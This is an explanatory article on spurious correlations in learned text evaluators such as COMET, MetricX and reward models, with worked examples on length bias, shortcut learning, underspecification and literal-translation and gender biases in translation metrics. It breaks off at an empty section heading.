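# Spurious correlations in learned evaluators trained on small sets of human ratings

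## What is a learned evaluator, and when is a correlation spurious?

A learned evaluator is a model that predicts how people would rate output such as a translation, a summary or a chatbot's reply. Paying people to read every output of every system soon becomes too slow and expensive, so researchers collect ratings from people and fit a model to them. They then compare the model's scores with further human ratings, and if the two agree well enough, they use the model in place of the raters.

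That check is easier to pass than it looks. If a dialogue evaluator is tested on replies by professional writers and on ungrammatical nonsense, raters will score the professional replies high and the nonsense low. A simple grammar checker would agree with them almost perfectly, even though it doesn't use what the other speaker said. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) gives this example. If the same checker were tested on fluent replies, only half of them relevant, its agreement with the raters would disappear, which could not have been predicted from the first test's results.

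### Kinds of evaluator

Some automatic scores involve no learning from people. BLEU and ROUGE, the old standards for translation and summarisation, count the words and word sequences that an output shares with a human-written reference answer. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) puts these overlap scores in a separate family from evaluators that learn from human judgements, and says the learned evaluators correlate best with people.

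The most direct way to learn from ratings is regression. COMET, the machine translation evaluator that Rei, Stewart and colleagues introduced in *COMET* (2020), works this way, and *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) describes the training method. The developers take a language model already trained on text in many languages and add a small output layer that produces a single number. They then train the model to bring that number close to the raters' score, given a source sentence, a translation and a reference translation. A reference-free evaluator predicts the score without the reference. MetricX-25, a recent evaluator from Google Translate, can work either way. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, built it on a 12-billion-parameter model and trained it on ratings from 2015 to 2023, plus a small share of synthetic examples. Some of the synthetic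 examples are fluent translations of the wrong sentence, which are rare in the ordinary rating data.

Reward models are learned evaluators that supply the training signal for a language model, and they usually learn from choices. Each training item holds a prompt x, the response y⁺ that a person preferred and the response y⁻ that the person rejected. The model gives each response a score r, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into a probability:

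P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = exp(r(x, y⁺)) / [exp(r(x, y⁺)) + exp(r(x, y⁻))]

Training raises this probability for the choices people made. Scores of 3 and 2 give a probability of about 0.73, and so do scores of 103 and 102, because only the difference counts. The data therefore don't determine what a good score is in absolute terms. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trains its reward model this way, using a 72-billion-parameter language model and a single pass over the preference data.

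Entailment models predict something narrower, whether one text follows from another. For summaries, they test faithfulness, or whether the article supports the summary's claims. One such evaluator, FactCC, is trained on automatically transformed sentences from news articles. Another, DAE, uses human annotations of single words and the grammatical links between them. Durmus and colleagues describe other substitutes for ratings in dialogue research. MAUDE learns to tell real replies from corrupted ones, and DialogRPT learns from replies and upvotes on Reddit, which users did not give as ratings of quality. FactCC and MAUDE are borderline cases of a learned evaluator because human ratings are used only to test the finished model.

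A language-model judge is a general language model prompted to score an output or pick the better of two, so it needs no rating data of its own. The distinction between these judges and the other kinds of evaluator is blurry. In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) group models that are only prompted with Prometheus, a Llama model fine-tuned to score text against a rubric.

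### How people rate outputs

WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, has compared competing systems since 2006, and its organisers have changed the rating protocol several times. Three of the protocols below come from WMT, and the last is the usual one for chatbots.

| Protocol | What the rater does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct assessment (DA) | Judges the translation as a whole | A score from 0 to 100 |
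| Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) | Marks every error with its severity and category | Penalty points, generally 1 for a minor and 5 for a major error |
| Error Span Annotation (ESA) | Marks minor and major errors, then judges the whole | A score from 0 to 100 |
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two outputs | A preference, with no absolute score |

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar et al., 2024) points out that the MQM formula does not adjust for length. A passage with two major errors scores −10, and if the passage and its translation are repeated, the score becomes −20. An evaluator trained on such scores can therefore learn to rely on length even when the sample contains no chance correlation between length and quality.

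MQM also needs trained experts, who can charge twice as much as other bilingual raters and take longer on each segment (a sentence or a paragraph). Kocmi and colleagues estimate that an MQM rating can cost up to about ten times as much as a direct assessment. They designed ESA as a compromise, and it cut the median time per paragraph from 38 seconds to 29. A newer variant shows raters several translations of the same document side by side. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators rate English–Japanese output this way. With three translations shown together, the average time per segment fell from 77.8 seconds to 53.7, and the raters disagreed somewhat less.

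On average, they still disagreed by 17 points on a 100-point scale. Rating noise of this size is normal. When Kocmi and colleagues had a new team repeat an MQM rating of English–German translations, the new team marked 0.53 errors per segment, compared with the original team's 3.37. The researchers attributed the gap mainly to who the raters were. Preferences are no more reliable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that people make these judgements under particular instructions, in a particular culture and often in a hurry, and that two reasonable people may choose differently.

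Human ratings are expensive, so samples are small. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, note that human evaluations often contain too few ratings to tell two systems apart with confidence. Training sets for evaluators pool many such evaluations, so their totals can look large. *BLEU Meets COMET* (2023) reports 950,069 rated segments in the WMT data from 2017 to 2020, but these cover 32 language pairs, an average of roughly 30,000 per pair. *CometKiwi* (2022) had 9,000 direct assessments for most of its language pairs. Outside translation, Eigler and colleagues list 22,000 annotations in the summarisation dataset RoSE and 40,000 in MOCHA, which covers question answering.

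Evaluators for less well-resourced languages are trained on much less data. The training data in *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) range from 2,023 items for English–Odia to 12,164 for English–Hindi. *SSA-COMET* (2025) had 1,600 samples and two raters for translation from Portuguese into Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique. It kept only the more reliable rater's work for training, so the training ratings for that language pair reflect one person's judgement.

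A set with many ratings can also be narrow. *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET* (2023) describes a WMT collection that covers 46 African language pairs and eight translation systems, but all the translations are of the same 99 sentences, and a single annotator judged each translation. More ratings do not always help, either. *MetricX-24* (2024) reports leaving out some of the crowd workers' direct assessments because the model did worse with them.

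### Measuring agreement

Meta-evaluation is the comparison of an evaluator's scores with human ratings. Four measures are common. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation calculated on ranks, so only the order matters. Kendall correlation is the share of output pairs that the evaluator orders as the raters do, minus the share that it orders the other way. Pairwise system accuracy averages each system's scores, then gives the share of system pairs for which the evaluator and the raters pick the same winner.

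Suppose raters score four outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an evaluator scores them 1, 2, 8 and 5. The evaluator reverses the order of the last two outputs but ranks the other five pairs correctly. Pearson correlation is 0.73, Spearman is 0.80 and Kendall is 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67. If the four numbers were averages for four systems, pairwise accuracy would be 5/6, or 83%. If the 8 were a 20, Pearson correlation would drop to 0.44, but the other three measures would not change, because the order would be the same.

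The level at which agreement is measured matters at least as much as the formula. Example-level agreement concerns single outputs, and system-level agreement concerns averages over many outputs. Juraska and colleagues report that on English–German translations from 2024, MetricX-25 reached about 55% on a form of pairwise accuracy for single segments and about 86% on a related measure for whole systems. Much of an evaluator's error on single outputs cancels out in an average, but a consistent preference for long outputs would not cancel out if one system writes longer outputs than another.

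Developers have no standard way to report how well an evaluator correlates with human ratings. Oliva and colleagues reviewed the original validation of a range of evaluators and found that the tasks, datasets, correlation measures and levels of analysis differed nearly throughout. For example, BLEU's validation used Pearson correlation over systems, while Prometheus's used it over single outputs. Readers therefore learn rather little from a claim that an evaluator "correlates well with humans" if it omits these details.

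### The definition of a spurious correlate

All of these measures depend on which outputs go into the comparison, and Durmus and colleagues build their definition on that fact. Write F(x, y) for the evaluator's score of output y given input x, H(x, y) for the human rating, and S(x, y) for some feature of the output, such as its length or its share of correct grammar. Let p_eval be the distribution of examples on which researchers measure agreement, and p_test a second distribution that someone has constructed with care. S is a spurious correlate if it correlates with H under p_eval but not under p_test. The evaluator F is spuriously correlated with S if two things hold:

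1. corr(F, H) is high under p_eval but not under p_test.
2. F still correlates with S under p_test.

In words, the evaluator stops agreeing with people once the feature and the ratings come apart, and it goes on following the feature.

For the grammar checker, suppose p_test contains equal numbers of four kinds of reply: apt and grammatical, apt and ungrammatical, off-topic and grammatical, and off-topic and ungrammatical. If raters judge only whether a reply is apt, neither grammar nor the checker's score correlates with their ratings in this set, but the checker's score still correlates perfectly with grammar, so both conditions hold. The second condition is needed because an evaluator that produced random numbers on unfamiliar text would meet the first, but its fault would have nothing to do with grammar. A set of uniformly fluent replies, like the one at the start, would show the loss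 of agreement but can't be used to test the second condition, because a feature that never varies can't correlate with anything.

The definition has two weaknesses. First, it is about correlation, so it can't prove that the evaluator uses S; F might be following a third feature that accompanies S in both distributions. Durmus and colleagues allow for this by writing that the evaluators they studied "may" rely on such features. Second, the definition doesn't explicitly restrict the choice of p_test, so someone could make almost any feature look spurious, even a good one, by collecting odd examples until it no longer correlates with the ratings. To prevent this, p_test must resemble the outputs people will want to evaluate, a requirement the definition leaves unstated.

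### Other meanings of "spurious"

In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) surveyed 287 machine-learning papers and found the same difficulty across the field, where researchers ask for correlations that generalise but rarely specify to which data. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, which arises by chance or because a third variable drives the other two. Only 12 of the papers (4%) used a causal definition. In 44%, a correlation counted as spurious if it failed to hold on new data, in 36% if the feature was irrelevant to the task, in 28% if it did harm, and in 18% if a person doing the task would not use it. Many papers mixed several of these definitions.

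The choice of meaning matters because the same correlation can be spurious under one meaning and not under another. The range of the tides correlates with the brightness of the night because the moon drives both. A statistician calls that correlation spurious, but Bell and Wang observe that it is stable enough to predict one from the other. For learned evaluators, the useful meaning is the one about new data. From here on, a spurious correlate is a feature that correlates with human ratings in the data at hand but not in a test distribution that separates the feature from quality. The term does not imply anything about causes.

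The formal definition can miss one kind of failure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions that a labeller may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. Confidence then causes the high rating, so the correlation is not spurious in the statistical sense. The two conditions may not catch the failure either, because they use H as the standard, and the same raters would still reward confidence in a new test set. Detecting it requires ratings from someone who has checked the answers.

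## How does an evaluator come to rely on a feature unrelated to quality?

A feature unrelated to quality can match a set of human ratings by chance, especially if the set is small. It can also match them systematically, because the way developers chose the texts, systems or raters ties the feature to the ratings. Collecting more ratings of the same kind gets rid of chance matches but not systematic ones, which recur in every new batch. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (Fan, Han and Liu, 2013) compares the chance kind to finding two unrelated people who look alike and the systematic kind to bumping into an acquaintance, both of which happen easily in a big city.

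### Chance matches

Suppose a researcher measures d features of n rated outputs, and none of the features has anything to do with the ratings. A typical correlation between a feature and the ratings will be small, around 1/√n. The largest of the d correlations will be bigger, and a rule of thumb puts it at about

√(2 ln d / n)

Across n ratings, each feature's correlation, multiplied by √n, behaves roughly like a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The most extreme of d such draws is about √(2 ln d), so the largest correlation among d features is about √(2 ln d)/√n. With 1,000 features, this gives 0.37 for 100 ratings, 0.09 for the 1,600 Emakhuwa samples behind SSA-COMET, and 0.04 for 10,000 ratings. The number of features matters much less than the number of ratings, since even a million features would raise the figure for 100 ratings only from 0.37 to 0.53.

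The rule gives a value that is slightly too high. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) gives the limiting distribution behind it, which includes a correction that lowers the typical value for 1,000 features and 100 ratings to about 0.34. The rule also assumes that the features are independent. Real features of a text overlap (long outputs have more words, sentences and commas), so 1,000 of them offer fewer separate chances of a match.

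By contrast, flexible models increase the danger of chance correlations, because they can combine features and so search many more candidates than any list contains. In *Challenges of Big Data Analysis*, Fan and colleagues simulated 60 observations of 6,400 unrelated variables. The rule predicts that the best single variable will correlate with the target at about 0.54. The best combination of four matched the target so closely that they call the two practically indistinguishable. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) notes that at a fixed sample size, the largest chance correlation can approach 1 as the number of features grows. A neural evaluator builds its own features, so nobody knows d, the number of candidates. For such a model, the rule is more useful for estimating how fast the danger shrinks (four times the ratings halve it) than how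 large it is.

The number of ratings can also overstate how much independent evidence the evaluator has about a feature. The WMT collection for African languages has only 99 source sentences, and translations of the same sentence share its topic, so for a feature like topic the effective sample size is closer to 99 than to the number of translations.

Chance correlations are easy to detect. Bell and Wang give the example of a correlation between the phase of the moon and air quality that appears in one sample and disappears in the next. An evaluator that relies on such a correlation will do badly on held-out ratings, even if they come from the same source as its training data. This check is weaker if the held-out set is also small and developers use it to choose among dozens of evaluators, because the one that scores best may do so by chance.

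### Systematic matches

Fan and colleagues attribute systematic correlations to selection bias, measurement error and omitted variables, all of which can affect human ratings. If the weak systems in a sample also write short outputs, length will predict the ratings in every batch from the sampled systems. The ratings used to train ADEM, an early dialogue evaluator, correlated with length. A scoring formula can create a correlation by itself, as MQM's does with length, and raters who share one idea of good output can also create one.

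Randomly shuffling the data can show whether correlations go beyond chance. Fan and colleagues used 148 samples from prostate cancer studies to fit a model that predicted one gene's activity from that of 12,718 others. They then correlated the model's errors with each gene's activity, once in the real data and once after a shuffle that broke any true link. The real data contained more large correlations than the shuffled data.

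A researcher could shuffle the human ratings among outputs to check whether a correlation is due to chance. If length correlates with the real ratings much more strongly than any feature does with the shuffled ones, its correlation is probably not due to chance. But relevance and accuracy would pass this test too, so the test can't distinguish them from a spurious feature that consistently correlates with ratings in this domain.

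### A worked example with two features

Even a perfectly fitted evaluator with unlimited ratings can rely on a spurious correlate. Let Q be the true quality of an output and L its length, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. In the training domain they correlate at r = 0.6. The evaluator can measure length exactly, but it can't observe quality directly. All it has is a noisy signal

X = Q + noise

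where the noise has variance 1 and is unrelated to Q and L. Half of the variation in X is therefore noise. The evaluator predicts quality as aX + bL, and least squares chooses the weights a and b that make the average squared error as small as possible.

At the best weights, the errors are uncorrelated with both X and L. (If they weren't, a small change in the weights would reduce the error further.) X has variance 2, its covariance with Q is 1 and its covariance with L is r, so this requirement gives two equations:

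2a + rb = 1

ra + b = r

From the second equation, b = r(1 − a). Putting that into the first gives

a = (1 − r²)/(2 − r²) = 0.64/1.64 = 0.39

b = r/(2 − r²) = 0.6/1.64 = 0.37

Length gets almost as much weight as the only signal that reflects quality. Now move the evaluator to a domain where length and quality correlate at some other value, ρ. Its agreement with true quality is

(a + bρ) / √(2a² + b² + 2abρ)

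| Domain | ρ | Agreement using X and L | Agreement using X alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Length and quality unrelated | 0 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Relation reversed | −0.6 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

The evaluator that uses length as a shortcut scores higher in the training domain (0.78 versus 0.71, first row). A developer who compares the two evaluators on held-out ratings from that domain will therefore choose it, with no warning that it does worse in the other two domains.

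The fitting correctly gives length weight because X is a noisy measure of quality and length contains information about quality that X has lost. Collecting ten times as many ratings wouldn't remove that weight, because it would only estimate the same weights more precisely. Averaging ratings from more raters per output wouldn't help either, because random rater error doesn't change the best weights.

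The example also meets the formal definition of a spurious correlate. Where length and quality are unrelated, the evaluator agrees less with quality, but its scores still correlate with length at 0.55. In a new domain, an evaluator that uses length outperforms one that uses X alone as long as length and quality correlate above about 0.35. But a developer who has ratings only from the training domain can't know whether the correlation is that high elsewhere.

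D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call cases like this structural failures. They cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information missing from the photograph, so the best predictor on that data had to use the ink. The ink would be useless in a clinic where the model sees the lesion before any doctor has marked it.

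### Why networks prefer features that are easy to compute

Least squares gives length the weight that its predictive value justifies, but neural networks often give an easy feature more weight than that. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains this by distinguishing a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily the model can extract it from the input.

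Hermann and colleagues built artificial classification data with a core feature and a shortcut. The core feature indicated the right class 90% of the time. The shortcut was no more reliable than the core feature, but it was more available because they multiplied its signal by a larger factor. They trained networks on 3,200 examples and measured how much each one relied on the shortcut. Since the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would rely on the shortcut a little, as in the worked example, so they subtracted that reliance and called the remainder the shortcut bias.

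When the features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive. Linear models showed little of this bias. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks had more. In an image experiment, a standard vision network, ResNet-18, relied more on whichever object took up more pixels, even when the smaller object was more predictive.

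Neural networks' preference for simple features can be extreme. In the experiments of *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), each feature was enough to predict the label perfectly, but the networks used only the simplest. Randomising all the complex features left their outputs unchanged. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) also made several cues equally valid, and the networks tended to choose them in a certain order, such as colour before orientation. The paper attributes this to simple cues corresponding to many more settings of a network's weights than complex ones, which makes training more likely to end at a simple cue.

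The theory in Hermann and colleagues' paper suggests that nonlinear networks inevitably develop a shortcut bias, but the features they favour can change. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), changing the activation function (the nonlinear step inside each unit) was enough to shift a network's preference from simple image features to complex ones. The altered networks still took shortcuts, so the two findings are compatible.

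All of these experiments used artificial data or images, so applying their results to evaluators of text is an inference, though a reasonable one, because a model can get a summary's length by counting but has to compare each claim with the article to check it.

The amount of data matters too, in a way that qualifies the claim that more ratings don't cure a systematic match. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. The total cost of a model is

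bits to describe the model + N × wasted bits per example

where N is the number of examples and the wasted bits measure how far the model's predictions fall short of the best possible ones. Take some invented numbers. A model that uses only length costs 1,000 bits and wastes 0.5 bits per rating. A model that reads for quality costs 6,000 bits and wastes 0.3. The extra 5,000 bits pay for themselves after 5,000/0.2 = 25,000 ratings, and beyond that point the learner drops length.

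But suppose a third model uses both length and quality, needs 7,000 bits to describe, and wastes only 0.2 bits per rating. Its total falls below the quality-only model's after 10,000 ratings, when the length-only model still has the lowest total of the three. The quality-only model therefore never has the lowest total. More data of the same kind removes a simple shortcut only if the shortcut doesn't improve predictions once the model can measure quality well. In this example, length still improves predictions, so it stays in the model.

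More data can even lead an evaluator to rely on an unreliable cue, because some of these cues are too complex to learn from a small dataset. Marty and colleagues tested this idea by adding watermarks to images of handwritten digits, which a network could exploit only by memorising many patterns. They report that networks switched between features in the order their theory predicts. Similarly, an evaluator might need many ratings before it could learn to recognise which system wrote a translation and score it by the system's reputation instead of the text.

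### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In the worked example, everyone who fits enough ratings gets the same weights, but neural networks are less predictable. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Arbitrary details, such as the random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples), then determine which of those models the developer gets.

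An epidemic is a simple illustration. Early case numbers determine only the growth rate, which is the transmission rate minus the recovery rate (one divided by the length of the infectious period). A transmission rate of 0.3 a day with a 10-day infectious period gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with a 2-day period, so both fit the early data equally well. In the standard model, however, the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with about 5%.

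Comparing identically trained models can distinguish structural failure from underspecification. The models should all fail in the same way if they have to use a shortcut to fit the data well (structural failure), but only some will fail if they can fit the data just as well without it (underspecification).

D'Amour and colleagues trained models on a task close to a learned evaluator's, predicting how similar people judge two sentences to be. They pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, changing only the random seeds. All 100 models' predictions correlated with the human scores at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between these results and the real share of women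 in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. Test accuracy was only weakly related to the strength of a model's gender association (rank correlation 0.21).

Some equally accurate models relied on the shortcut much less, so a good evaluator doesn't have to depend on it. A validation result applies only to the trained model that was tested. A developer who retrains an evaluator with the same code and ratings can't assume that the new copy has the same faults.

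Reward models show the same pattern. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes, using five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds. Models with the same task and size had nearly identical accuracy on held-out data. The largest models for a chatbot-helpfulness task averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when the models scored 16 new responses to a prompt, two models with different pretraining seeds gave the highest score to different responses more than half the time, on both the helpfulness task and a summarisation task.

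*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that ten reward models gave the same responses different rewards, even though they shared a pretrained network and differed only in a small output layer. Adding a constant to each model's scores would not have removed the differences. This is weaker evidence, because two models would also differ in this way if one gave exactly double the other's rewards, yet they would rank the responses identically.

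### What pretraining changes

Nearly all current evaluators start from a language model pretrained on a large body of text. Pretraining can't change the correlation between length and the ratings, but it may reduce the evaluator's reliance on length by making quality easier to detect.

If the noise in X in the worked example had variance 0.25 instead of 1, the weight on length would fall from 0.37 to 0.17. Agreement would be 0.91 in the training domain, 0.88 where length and quality are unrelated, and 0.85 where the relation is reversed. Using length would still appear to help on the training domain's test set, but it would do much less harm elsewhere.

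Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) give some support for this reasoning, using image data, in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*. They argue that how much difficulty a spurious feature causes depends on how strongly it correlates with the label, how easy it is to learn and how hard the real target is to learn. In a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, they found that the background caused more difficulty when they added noise to the bird and less when they added it to the background.

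Evaluators also pick up biases from pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues found that models from the same pretraining run tended to have similarly strong or weak gender associations when working out which person a pronoun refers to. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same pretraining seed overrated the same responses, while reward models from other pretraining runs gave those responses significantly lower scores. If two evaluators are built on the same language model, their agreement is therefore poor evidence that either is right.

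Larger models did not close that gap, but the largest had only 3 billion parameters, a quarter of MetricX-25's size. Both teams pretrained every language model they tested, so their results show that the choice of pretraining run matters, but do not show how much pretraining reduces reliance on shortcuts.

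## Why does the risk grow when the ratings express one standard of good output?

A dataset has an implicit standard when its raters, guidelines and texts all reflect one idea of good output that the dataset never records. In news translation, for example, good translations usually stay close to the wording of the source, so closeness predicts high ratings even if the raters care only about meaning. A joke may need a much freer translation, but an evaluator trained only on news ratings has no examples that show this.

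If a dataset covers several standards, a convention that goes with high ratings under one may go with low ratings under another, and the evaluator can learn not to rely on it. A dataset with one standard contains no such counterexamples, however many ratings it has.

### How a dataset comes to hold one standard

Written guidelines are the most visible source of a shared standard. The rubric in *Beyond Literal Mapping* (2026), a study of slang, idioms and other non-literal language, gives a word-for-word translation of slang 2 out of 4 if readers can still guess the general meaning. Raters with a different rubric might score the same translation quite differently.

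The texts being rated can matter more than the rating guideline. *ACES* (2022), a collection of tests for translation evaluators, points out that MQM lists overly literal translation as an error, including literal translation of idioms. It also suggests that evaluators had probably seen few idioms in their training ratings. Raters can apply a rule about idioms only to texts that contain them, so the rule has little effect on the ratings when few texts do.

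The standard that ratings express also depends on which systems produced the translations. If a system departs from the source mostly by mistake, its closer translations will tend to get higher ratings. Newer systems can depart from the source to preserve something else, such as a rhyme. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2026) describes a Soviet comedy in which a kindergarten director, playing the wolf in a children's show, introduces himself with a rhymed couplet. GPT-5.2 translated it as unrhymed prose in every run. Claude Opus 5.5 always rhymed it once the prompt identified the line as a famous quotation. An evaluator trained only on ratings of GPT-5.2's versions couldn't learn that a rhyme is worth some loss of literal accuracy.

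A small pool of raters narrows the standard further, and averaging can hide any remaining disagreement. Suppose three people rate two translations of a joke. Two want the translation to stay close to the original wording, so they give the literal version 90 and the free version 50. The third wants the translation to be funny and gives the literal version 50 and the free version 90. The averages are 77 for the literal version and 63 for the free one. Three people who all mildly preferred the literal version could have produced the same averages. If the dataset keeps only the averages, the evaluator learns the majority's standard as if everyone held it.

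### Mixing two genres

The two-feature example shows how much a second genre can help. In this version, closeness to the source, C, replaces length, and the evaluator again predicts quality Q from C and a noisy signal X. The correlation between C and Q is +0.6 in news translation but −0.6 in humorous translation, because literal versions tend to lose the joke.

Assume that C and Q have mean 0 and variance 1 in both genres, and that X is equally noisy in both. If a share h of the ratings comes from humorous texts, the correlation in the pooled data is

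r = 0.6(1 − h) − 0.6h = 0.6(1 − 2h)

and the weight on closeness is r/(2 − r²), as before.

| Humorous share of the ratings | Pooled correlation | Weight on closeness | Agreement with quality in news | Agreement with quality in humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Every row has the same number of ratings. If a developer who can afford 10,000 ratings uses 2,000 of them for humour, agreement falls by about 0.02 on news and rises by 0.25 on humour.

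The weights in the table depend on the assumption of equal means. If the humorous translations were on average both freer and worse than the news translations, pooling the genres would itself create a positive correlation between closeness and quality, and the weight on closeness would fall more slowly than in the table.

An evaluator that could recognise the genre could do better than one that gives closeness no weight. It could weight closeness at +0.37 in news and −0.37 in humour, and reach 0.78 in both. A neural evaluator might learn to do this, but only from ratings that include both genres.

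### Idioms, jokes and web novels

Idioms are a simple real example because their literal translations are usually wrong. In *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026) collected English sentences such as "He only cleans his apartment once in a blue moon", each with a literal and an idiomatic translation. They made 163 such sets across nine target languages and combined them into longer passages. They divided each evaluator's average score for the literal translations by its average for the idiomatic ones, so a ratio above 1 means the evaluator scored the literal versions higher on average.

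CometKiwi, the reference-free counterpart of COMET, had a ratio above 1 in all nine languages, reaching 1.45 for Greek. XCOMET-XL, a later evaluator that also marks words as errors, favored the literal versions in eight languages, as did the largest MetricX model from 2023. The 2024 successor to that MetricX model, which has the same number of parameters, favored the idiomatic versions in all nine. Marmonier and colleagues suggest that the newer model benefited from more MQM ratings, from learning to score with and without references, or from both, but their comparison can't separate these causes.

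Narrow ratings are probably only part of the explanation. The smallest MetricX-24 model preferred literal translations in seven languages, while the two larger ones preferred idiomatic translations in every language tested. Recognising that a French idiom matches an English one requires memorised knowledge, and larger models can store more of it. In the two-feature example, a model that hasn't memorised the idiom has a noisier X, so it gives more weight to closeness. Several small language-model judges also preferred literal translations, although the researchers only prompted them and did not train them on ratings. Only Google's Gemma-4-31B, among the judges, consistently preferred the idiomatic versions.

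Jokes are harder, because a good translation may have little wording in common with the source. Zamaraeva and colleagues studied 71 "memes", which are lines from five Soviet comedies that Russian speakers still quote in everyday conversation. They took the selection from an online poll of film fans. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated the films' full subtitles into English under six conditions. In one, the model received no help. In others, it received a list of the memes, the list with a human-approved explanation of each line, or approved translations to copy.

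One researcher then marked the errors in the meme lines without knowing which condition produced each translation. The table compares those marks with the scores of three reference-free evaluators on the same lines. The first two columns of figures give the average Spearman correlation between the human and automatic rankings of the six conditions. The last two give the correlation over about 400 individual translated lines per model.

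| Evaluator | Conditions, GPT-6 Sol | Conditions, Opus 5.5 | Single lines, GPT-6 Sol | Single lines, Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | −0.67 | −0.55 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| XCOMET-XL | −0.31 | −0.09 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| MetricX-24 (smallest) | −0.61 | −0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The evaluators tended to rank unaided translation among the best conditions and translation with the explanations among the worst, roughly the reverse of the human ranking. Zamaraeva and colleagues attribute this to the evaluators giving higher scores to translations that stay close to the source. When they shuffled CometKiwi's scores among the conditions, the shuffled rankings almost always matched the human ranking more closely than the real one did, but XCOMET's −0.09 could easily be chance.

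On single lines, the correlations were weak but positive. This may be because the evaluators tended to give lower scores to jokes that had come out badly overall, even though they scored the more literal version of a given joke higher.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed with the human ranking much better than the other evaluators did, at 0.80 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.73 for Opus 5.5. It had received the approved explanation and translation of every line, so it didn't have to guess the standard. This supports the idea that the other evaluators did worse because they lacked the standard, although Sonnet is also a different kind of model.

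The study's only human evaluator had also approved the explanations, and scored only one translation per condition. The study used the smallest MetricX-24 model, which had given higher scores to literal translations of idioms in most languages, so the study's results may not apply to the two larger models.

Web novels, serialised fiction full of slang and invented terms, provide some further evidence. In *DITING*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked three experts to rate 300 Chinese–English translations. COMET's scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.47, but CometKiwi's correlated at only −0.03. The researchers think CometKiwi's training data probably differed too much from online fiction, but they didn't test this. COMET's advantage may come from the reference translation, which is an example of what an expert considers good. BLEU, which also uses the reference but isn't trained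 on ratings, reached 0.47 too. The 300 translations are a small sample of the genre because they came from only 12 source sentences, each translated by 25 models.

Results for social media are similar. In *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026), people rated 1,444 Chinese–English pairs for accuracy, cultural appropriateness and format. CometKiwi's scores correlated with these ratings at 0.21, and XCOMET's at 0.06.

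### Gender

Grammatical gender allows a cleaner test because researchers can change it without changing the rest of a translation. *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) used pairs of human translations that differed only in gender-related words. It tested 11 reference-free evaluators, seven trained and four prompted, on translations from English into eight languages.

When the English sentence didn't indicate a person's gender, the masculine and feminine translations were equally correct, but most evaluators scored the masculine one higher. Most also scored gender-neutral translations below gendered ones. When a word such as "her" did indicate the gender, most evaluators still chose the wrong form more often for women than for men. XCOMET-XL made this error 1.8 times as often for women as for men.

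When only the preceding sentence revealed the gender, CometKiwi chose wrongly 28% of the time if it received that sentence in English. Adding a translation of that sentence cut the error rate to 19%, but nearly all of the improvement was on men. The ratio of its error rate for women to its error rate for men rose from 0.84 to 6.7. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have chosen the set-up with the translation.

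Zaranis and colleagues didn't identify the cause of the preference. Masculine forms may be more common in the rated translations, but the prompted language models showed the preference too, so pretraining text probably contributes.

### Fitting a test set and its raters

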